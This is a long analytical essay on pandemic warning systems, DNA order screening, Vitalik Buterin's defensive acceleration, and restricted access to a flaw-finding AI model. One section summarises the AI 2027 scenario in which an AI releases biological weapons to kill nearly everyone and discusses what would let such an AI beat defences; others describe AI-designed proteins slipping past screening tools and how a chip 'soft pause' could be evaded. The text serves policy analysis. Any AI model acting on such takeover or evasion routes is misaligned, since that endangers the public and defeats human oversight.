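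Thorough searching also makes the official figures look worse. At one point 150,000 field workers were searching the Indian subcontinent, and they found many more infected villages than anyone had reported. An official whose career depended on low numbers would have had a good reason not to look. Henderson replaced the count of vaccinations with a single goal of zero cases, and late in the campaign the programme paid rewards to people who reported a case. Some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

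After smallpox was eradicated, the remaining danger came from those who still held the virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that probably came from a laboratory in her building. More than 70 laboratories had reported stocks of the virus in the mid-1970s, and WHO persuaded them to destroy their stocks or send them to one of two official stores, in the United States and Russia. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storage room that nobody had known to inspect.

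### What delayed the warning about Covid-19

Doctors in Wuhan noticed Covid-19 before any national system detected it. Zhang Jixian, who worked at a city hospital, reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to local health authorities on 27 December 2019. On 30 December Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat, and police reprimanded him four days later.

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report infections directly to Beijing. But in December 2019, according to the *New York Times*, hospitals deferred to local officials, who preferred not to pass on bad news. Detection was decentralised and hospitals could alert the central government directly, but local officials were still able to block the reports. China did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020, and it closed off Wuhan three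 days later.

Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken its control measures one week earlier. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 86% of cases, and three weeks earlier 95%. These figures are consistent with cases roughly tripling each week. Governments' hesitation added to the delay caused by late reporting. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, but so many governments waited to see what would happen that the independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 "a lost month".

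In the United States, the central agency responsible for testing, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sent out test kits in early February, but many state laboratories found that one component did not work. Federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. The rules had a good reason, since bad tests do harm, but they left the country dependent on the CDC's test. Helen Chu's flu-research group in Seattle, which already had thousands of nasal swabs, began testing them without permission in late February and soon found a teenager who had caught the virus locally. Officials told the group to stop because its laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients.

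### Central purchasing and distributed sequencing

A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January. Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, published the genome for the team on 11 January without official approval. Moderna and its US government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. Britain authorised the first vaccine with full trial results, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the 326 days between the genome's publication and that authorisation.

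Central funding shortened that period. The American programme Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion to six vaccines, and paid for factories and doses before anybody knew which would work. It deliberately chose two vaccines of each of three types. Three of the six had American authorisation by the end of February 2021, while others ran late. No hospital or small country could have afforded such a range of vaccines.

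COVAX, which bought vaccines jointly for many countries, aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of them. Rich countries had bought early supplies for themselves, and COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own epidemic, that supply stopped. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year. If every low-income country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people, vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in those countries.

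Sequencing worked well when many laboratories did it and shared their results. A British network of universities, public health laboratories and one large sequencing centre identified the Alpha variant in late 2020. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa found Omicron a year later. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The smallpox programme had paid people for reporting cases, but the flight bans penalised South Africa for reporting promptly, and other governments almost certainly noticed.

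### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to give countries something in return for such reports. It leaves the central exchange to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to up to 20% of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination, so detection and action would stay with national governments.

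Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). They missed the original deadline of May 2026. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries wanted anonymous access to genetic sequences, while poorer countries objected that anonymous users could not be held to their obligation to share benefits. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", though delegates thought positions were converging. On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)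 gave May 2027 as the new target. Once the annex is finished, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

### Protection that works before anyone identifies the pathogen

Ventilation, air filters, germicidal light and masks work against airborne pathogens in general, so a school can install filters before anyone knows an epidemic has begun. This is why Vitalik Buterin often uses clean air as an example of defensive technology.

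In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the rate at which it is removed. Suppose a classroom of 200 cubic metres replaces its air twice an hour, and virus particles also settle or decay at a rate equivalent to one more air change an hour. Two portable filters that each clean 400 cubic metres an hour add the equivalent of four air changes. The removal rate rises from three an hour to seven, so the amount of virus falls by 57%. At $250 per filter, equipping 6,000 classrooms with two each would cost a city of a million people about $3 per resident, plus electricity and replacement parts. The filters would protect a child sitting next to an infected classmate much less.

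Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2024 researchers at Columbia University reported that it removed 99.8% of an airborne virus in a working laboratory room. By 2025 small lamps cost around $500. The light produces some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

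The evidence on illness is much less impressive than these measurements of air. Amiran Baduashvili, Lisa Bero and colleagues reviewed 672 studies of indoor infection controls in 2025 and found that only about 9% looked at infections in people. A randomised trial in four Australian aged-care homes, published the same year in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in shared areas. Residents had about 9% fewer respiratory infections while the lamps were on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12%. Residents could still infect one another in bedrooms and during close care, which the lamps did not cover.

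Masks have been tested in better trials, though the effects are also modest. Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out and promoted masks in Bangladeshi villages, in a trial with over 340,000 adults. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 fell by about 9%, or 11% in villages given surgical masks. The trial measured the effect of persuading another 29% of people to wear masks, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone wore good ones.

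Even partial protection can slow an outbreak and leave more time to respond. Suppose each case infects two others every five days, half of this transmission happens in places with cleaner air, and the cleaner air prevents 60% of that half. Each case then infects 1.4 others. After 60 days, one initial case leads to about 57 new cases in the latest five-day generation, instead of about 4,100. The Australian trial suggests that 60% may be far too optimistic.

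Owners can install any of this without a central decision, but they may not bother. A restaurant owner pays for the filters, while most of the benefit goes to customers and the people those customers would later have infected. A building code would solve that problem and still let each owner choose the equipment.

### Pooling data from sewage

Wastewater monitoring detects infections even if the infected people have not seen a doctor. Most programmes test for particular pathogens, but metagenomic sequencing reads a large sample of all the genetic material present. Software then searches for fragments that resemble known viruses or are becoming more common.

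In January 2025 a Texas group that searches sewage for more than 3,000 viruses found measles in a Houston sample collected on the 7th. The city confirmed two cases in the same area ten days later. A new virus is harder to find because nobody knows which genetic fragments to look for. Suppose that when 1% of a city is infected, one fragment in 100 million comes from the new virus, and that analysts need ten such fragments to notice it. They would have to read about a billion fragments, and the sequencing alone might cost about $1,000. To notice the virus when only 0.1% of the city is infected, they would have to read ten times as many. If cases doubled every three days, the extra sequencing would let them notice the virus about ten days earlier.

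Wastewater sampling is local, but the data become much more useful when somebody compares cities. An odd fragment in one sewer may be harmless, but it deserves an investigation if it is growing more common in five cities. One body also tends to pay for the comparison. The CDC's national wastewater system had about $125 million a year, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting that to about $25 million. A single budget decision could therefore make hundreds of local sampling sites much less useful.

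### Who screens orders for DNA

Companies make DNA to order for research and medicine. Some check whether an ordered sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so staff at these companies are often the only people outside a laboratory who might notice a dangerous project.

Voluntary screening of gene orders developed after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history of screening as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. In November 2009, five companies with about 80% of the market founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen every gene order (*Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*,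 European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009).

The 80% figure may be out of date. *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, an undated page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, still gives it as the consortium's estimated share and concludes that about one order in five goes unscreened. But ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* used the same figure for the capacity of the five founders alone, and both the membership and the industry have grown since. Some non-members also screen, so the share of orders that companies screen is uncertain.

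Market share is also the wrong measure if attackers can choose their supplier. Roughly 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress. Five large companies could handle most orders and still leave an attacker with many others to try. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, argues that rules should be compulsory because one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work. A company that skips the checks also saves money and may win the order.

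### Is it really a weakest-link problem?

IFP disagrees with the weakest-link view. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. Similarly, if attackers don't know which companies screen orders, every order they place could trigger an investigation. In IFP's model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefits rise quickly once 50–60% of companies screen, and about 80% would be enough to reduce the risk substantially.

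How well screening works depends largely on what happens after a company refuses an order. Suppose an attacker picks companies at random, and those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders.

| Companies that screen | Chance that one order gets through | Chance that at least one of five does, if refusals have no consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% |

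If the first refusal leads immediately to an arrest, the attacker's chance of success is the figure in the middle column. If refused customers can try elsewhere, it is closer to the figure in the right column. So most of the benefit at 80% coverage comes from companies reporting refusals to someone who can investigate, rather than from the refusals themselves. LoJack worked similarly, because the police could follow its signal.

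The argument also holds only if attackers can't find out which companies don't screen. If they can, 80% coverage may stop very few of them, and screening becomes a weakest-link problem again.

### A flaw that the screening tools shared

In a blind test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), every screening tool correctly flagged more than 95% of the dangerous sequences, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. In most disagreements, a single tool differed from the rest, often because its makers defined "dangerous" differently. These results are encouraging, but the test used the kinds of sequence the tools were built to recognise.

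Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI protein-design software to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, and found that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the new versions. This was a common-cause failure, because tools from different makers all relied on resemblance to known threats. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the danger of the new versions remains a prediction.

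Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that its researchers worked in secret for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to repair the tools, and published only after most users had the improved versions. Andres Freund similarly told Linux distributors about the xz backdoor before telling the public. The repaired tools caught on average about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their function. A non-profit now holds the sensitive data and shares it only with researchers whom an expert committee approves.

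### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced its 2024 DNA screening framework with a stricter policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with a tool that NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised.

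Companies and laboratories will still detect dangerous sequences, but NIST will decide which sequences count as dangerous and test whether the tools find them. A university can lose its funding over one researcher's violation, so universities have a strong reason to watch their own laboratories. This common list will end many disagreements between tools, though a sequence missing from it could get past all of them.

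The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, whose suppliers may choose to screen but don't have to. A system of certified suppliers is also hard to reconcile with IFP's argument for keeping attackers unsure which suppliers screen, since researchers have to know which suppliers qualify and attackers could find out too. IFP warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this difficulty within one country.

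Two bills in Congress would make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory, and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for this in 2026, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also moving towards binding rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. IFP found one German company that had already started using a better screening tool for this reason.

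Biosecurity researchers gave the policy a cautious welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules leave older DNA-making machines in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering new DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural pandemics.

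## Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants societies to speed up the development of defensive technologies, a programme he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. One example is an air filter, which protects a classroom from a virus regardless of who released it or why. Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), added policies for AI in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), and defended it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) against a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone. The "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and "differential", because he wants defences that work without a trusted authority.

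### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The word "differential" comes from an older idea, differential technology development. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* defines this as changing when technologies arrive so that they can reduce one another's risks. Sandberg credits Bostrom with first stating the idea in 2014, though Bostrom had already recommended it in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Sandberg traces the practice to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

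The argument starts from Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but the delay is valuable if a protective technology arrives first. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come earlier, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

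His survey of past bans partly supports the conjecture. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one body both decides and enforces. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has held up fairly well, whereas American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy.

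Differential development does not specify who should control the protective technology. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would qualify as protective, since its purpose is to stop attacks. Buterin rejects it because everyone's safety would depend on the people who ran it.

### Mountains and castles

Buterin claims that places where defence is easy tend to have freer and more peaceful governments. His main example is Switzerland, where mountains helped a country with a weak central government survive among powerful neighbours. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where some societies long avoided rule by any state, and contrasts both with the open steppes of Eurasia. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then become their ruler.

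The mechanism is plausible, but the examples are selective. Afghanistan's mountains have frustrated many invaders without bringing its people peace or freedom. Buterin says he doesn't want the kind of defence medieval lords had in their castles. A castle protects its owner, who may be a tyrant, so Buterin's claim holds only if ordinary people control the defences.

A partial shift towards defence might make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The states do worst in between, where they must spend heavily on deterrence and any wars are large. This is a reason for caution about missile shields. It applies less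 to air filters, which don't make a neighbour feel a need to arm.

Buterin has a better argument from his experience with Gitcoin, a scheme that funds public projects according to how many people support them. He proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on how to respond to harm than on what to support, which is why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. Defensive technology reduces the number of these decisions. If computers are secure, there are fewer hackers to chase, and if vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

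He also cites nine polls he ran on social media. In all nine, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. The polls were small and his followers are not a random sample, but the results suggest that many people interested in the subject don't trust any single body to control AI.

### Four areas of defence

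Buterin divides defensive technologies into those that protect physical things and those that protect information. He then divides the first group by scale and the second by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Area | Some of his examples | What may still be central |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical systems | Local energy and food, satellite internet | The owner of the satellites |
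| Biology | Clean air, rapid tests, vaccines that local laboratories can make | Approval of vaccines |
| Computers, where the attacker is obvious | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs | A few chip and browser makers |
| Information, where people disagree about the attacker | Fact-checking, prediction markets, scam warnings | The platform that displays them |

The last column is not Buterin's, but it matters for his aim of avoiding a trusted centre. He praises Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, yet one American company owns it and decides where it works. He also admires Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, formerly Twitter. A note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Users therefore judge the notes, but X can still change the rules or switch the system off.

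Zero-knowledge proofs come closer to his ideal. They could let a voter prove that she is a citizen who hasn't yet voted without revealing which citizen she is. No official has to hold a list of who voted, so nobody can steal or misuse one.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Buterin's programme works only if defence can win. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, extra spending by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

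Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random and a defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
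| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Beyond the halfway point, the defender leaves the attacker fewer and fewer.

The average makes the defender's position look better than it is. If each side finds 99 of 100 flaws, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. Where a single flaw is enough to take over a hospital's computers, the defender gains little safety until it has found nearly all the flaws.

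The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that every repair reaches every user, but the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. On the other hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender does better if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which may happen if they use similar automated tools.

They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

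1. Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
2. With enough spending, the defender can fully protect every point.
3. With less spending, the attacker can find a poorly protected point.
4. The attack fails overall only if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them would interfere with one another. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through in a salvo of ten, and a hundred get through in a salvo of a thousand. So even if the defender adds an interceptor for each new missile, more missiles get through as the salvo grows.

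Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Filters don't meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's first condition, since they reduce infections without stopping them all. But an epidemic dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so partial protection everywhere can be enough to end it. This is the best reason to think Buterin's premise could hold in biology, though it is weaker if an attacker can infect a large share of the population directly.

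Historical evidence doesn't settle whether defence can be given the advantage over offence. Some people take the lack of a long-run trend in war deaths as evidence that the offence–defence balance rarely changes. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe objects that deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, make it easy to destroy a city, but nobody has used one in war since 1945, partly because leaders fear retaliation.

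### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario for how superhuman AI might develop. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030. The weapons silently infect almost everyone, and the AI then triggers them with a chemical spray.

Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are, even though it has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings. Sensors that read unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed.

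He estimates that such defences could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air would contribute a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people a factor of three, and stronger immunity in the airways a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one measles case infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would lower that number to one or less. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading.

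Buterin's estimate is optimistic. A factor of four means preventing 75% of transmission, whereas germicidal lamps in the Australian aged-care trial reduced infections by only about 9%. The trial does not refute him, because he is describing what better technology could achieve if people installed it everywhere, but it shows how much improvement is still needed.

His biological defences also have three preconditions:

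- Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security.
- It cannot hack everyone's defences at once.
- It does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all come to rely on one supplier. On the second, he expects computer security to eventually favour defence strongly, because developers will be able to run the best flaw-finding AI on their code before they release it. He acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic. His evidence includes a trend of falling error rates that an AI research tool compiled, which is weak support for such a large claim.

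To help people resist persuasion, he wants more varied media and a personal AI that runs on each user's own device and is loyal to that user. This AI wouldn't have to be as intelligent as the persuader. Few people may adopt such tools in time, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

All three conditions have to hold at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold would be 51%. They are probably not independent, since an AI far enough ahead to break one defence could probably break the others. This correlation raises both the chance that all three hold and the chance that all three fail.

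Buterin replies that the defenders do not need a complete victory. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from trying. This is a reasonable answer for that kind of attacker, but it does not work for the suicidal attackers in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whom the defences would have to stop.

Time is another difficulty. Buterin says his arguments become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive. When he wrote, the length of tasks that AI systems could complete on their own was doubling about every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months on a similar measure. Faster progress would leave less time to refit the world's buildings.

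### Cheap attacks and defences that can be turned

Some attacks cost far less to launch than to stop. At $3 per resident, the earlier estimate for the city of a million people, classroom filters for the whole world would cost about $24 billion, which is 2.4 million times the cost of a $10,000 laboratory. By this comparison, the offence–defence balance strongly favours the attacker.

But governments can afford $24 billion, and filters would also reduce ordinary infections every winter. The practical tests are whether people can afford the whole defence and whether they have everyday reasons to want it, and Buterin's favourite examples do well on both. A stockpile of antidotes to a poison that nobody has made yet would be much harder to justify.

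He concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise) or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He doubts that either would give an attacker a sudden and complete victory, and thinks it is easier to see how people could defend against them with similar means.

Defensive tools can also help attackers. A country that can shoot down most of its rival's missiles has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first. Buterin accepts that many technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, and treats this as a reason to refine the principle rather than abandon it.

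He also suggests a more worrying defence, a wearable device that could print medicines and inject them whenever its owner encountered a new infection. Anyone who hacked these devices could poison millions of people, whereas the worst likely result of hacking an air filter is that it stops working. One way to judge a defence, then, is to ask what an attacker could do after taking control of it.

This fits Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He adds that a powerful AI could take over a top-down defence system and use it to attack.

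### Liability and a pause button

Critics in AI safety told Buterin that if superintelligence might be a few years away, speeding up defence would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the development of dangerous AI. In 2025 he responded by proposing two policies that both require a central authority.

The first is legal liability for harm that AI causes. He would place much of it on users, because they decide what a system does. This would encourage companies to build tools that users closely control instead of agents that act independently. Since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also hold developers and the companies that offer AI services responsible. He prefers liability to rules based on training cost, which quickly become outdated. A Californian bill of 2024 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, but soon afterwards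 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a very capable model for about $6 million.

More unusually, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, a company that ignored a security patch for six months would risk paying for the damage. As under Varian's negligence rule, courts would set the standard of care and many separate owners would secure their own equipment. The policy suits d/acc well, but no court could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone, and Buterin admits that liability does little to restrain armies.

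If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support a "soft pause", which would aim to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a component that let them keep running only if they received three signatures every week. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would supply the signatures. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising all of them.

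This is a centralised defence, since any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced AI. Buterin tries to limit this power so that the bodies could not spy on anyone, exempt an army or single out a rival for shutdown. He also thinks the nuisance of connecting every week would make people resist extending the scheme to their own devices.

Requiring every signature makes an accidental shutdown more likely. If each body failed to sign by mistake once in 1,000 weeks, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 14% a year. If two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400, but no single body could order a pause. A shutdown would also affect AI systems used for defence.

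Buterin's warning about top-down defences applies here too. An attacker with chips that lacked the component could disable its competitors' chips by capturing just one of the three bodies. The attacker could use chips made before the rule. Until newer chips greatly outnumbered these older ones, the pause also could not remove 90% of computing power.

The pause fits awkwardly with the rest of the programme, but it is much less dangerous than a Panopticon on standby, because it involves no surveillance and its operators could not use it selectively. Buterin calls both policies stopgaps, since he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. The time they gain is useful only if people use it to build defences.

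### Who pays for safety

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomes Buterin's essay for bringing together ideas that people often think conflict. In his own work, he asks how a society can supply enough safety to match the power of its technology. Markets supply some kinds of safety well, such as airline safety, because airlines lose passengers if their planes crash. But a company that makes a pandemic slightly less likely protects billions of people who will never pay it.

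Buterin's principles make this problem harder. He wants defences to be open source and free of central control, but most companies make money from a product by controlling it. He therefore supports new ways to fund public goods, including quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses. This method gives broad support more weight than wealth. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, most of it from a central pool, whereas a project with a single $100 donation receives only $100.

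Quadratic funding favours popular projects over obscure but essential ones. Few members of the public would have voted for xz Utils, which had one tired maintainer. Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, tries to correct this by asking jurors how much one project contributed to another. Competing AI models estimate the comparisons that the jurors have no time to make, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

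### What people have built so far

Buterin has paid for much of the early work himself. In 2021 he received a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which funded two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Balvi supports open-source projects against airborne disease, including research on far-UVC light, air monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, vaccine development and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of epidemics.

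Defensive acceleration has attracted investors too. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, describes a programme for founders of defensive companies run by the investment firm Entrepreneur First. The programme pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000, then spends another 12 weeks helping them raise money. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) ended a one-day summit on the subject, with Robin Hanson among the speakers.

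In January 2025 Buterin listed signs of progress, such as work on open-source vaccines, wider interest in indoor air quality, and government identity systems that use zero-knowledge proofs. These signs don't show that fewer people fell ill or lost money.

The evidence for Community Notes is better. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post fell by nearly half after a note appeared. The reduction over the post's whole life was much smaller, because notes often appear after most people have seen the post.

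Ethereum is the clearest test of deliberately distributing a defence. The Prysm client software once ran on more than 70% of the network, but its share had fallen below 45% by late 2023. Buterin attributes the fall to deliberate coordination rather than the market. At its earlier share, the Prysm bug of December 2025 would have left less than a third of the network voting, and Ethereum needs two-thirds to finalise blocks.

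Buterin is still developing the idea. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. Ethereum users left to themselves had gathered around one program, which suggests that such systems need continual maintenance.

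## Who should hold AI systems that find software flaws

Buterin's hope that computer security will come to favour defenders depends on who can use the best flaw-finding AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write the code to exploit them. Such a model could help a hospital repair its software or help a criminal break into it. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, and OpenAI later restricted its own strongest cyber models in a similar way. Both hoped to give defenders a head start, which is useful only if people can repair flaws and install the repairs before attackers have similar models.

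### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the first release. On 7 April Anthropic offered the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

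The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have fixed both flaws.

Partners send requests to the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so they can use it without holding a copy of its parameters. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance per year of letting a criminal into its account, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 87% a year. But the criminal could use the model only until somebody closed the account, whereas anyone who steals or downloads a model's parameters can keep them for ever.

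In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

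Choosing organisations by their reach makes sense for shared software such as Linux, where finding a flaw is a best-shot good, but it doesn't help protect software that only one organisation uses. Suppose the city's water company controls its pumps with a program that a contractor wrote in 2009. No Glasswing partner has a reason to examine that program, and the water company is too small to be a partner. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the 200 or so with access were one in a thousand.

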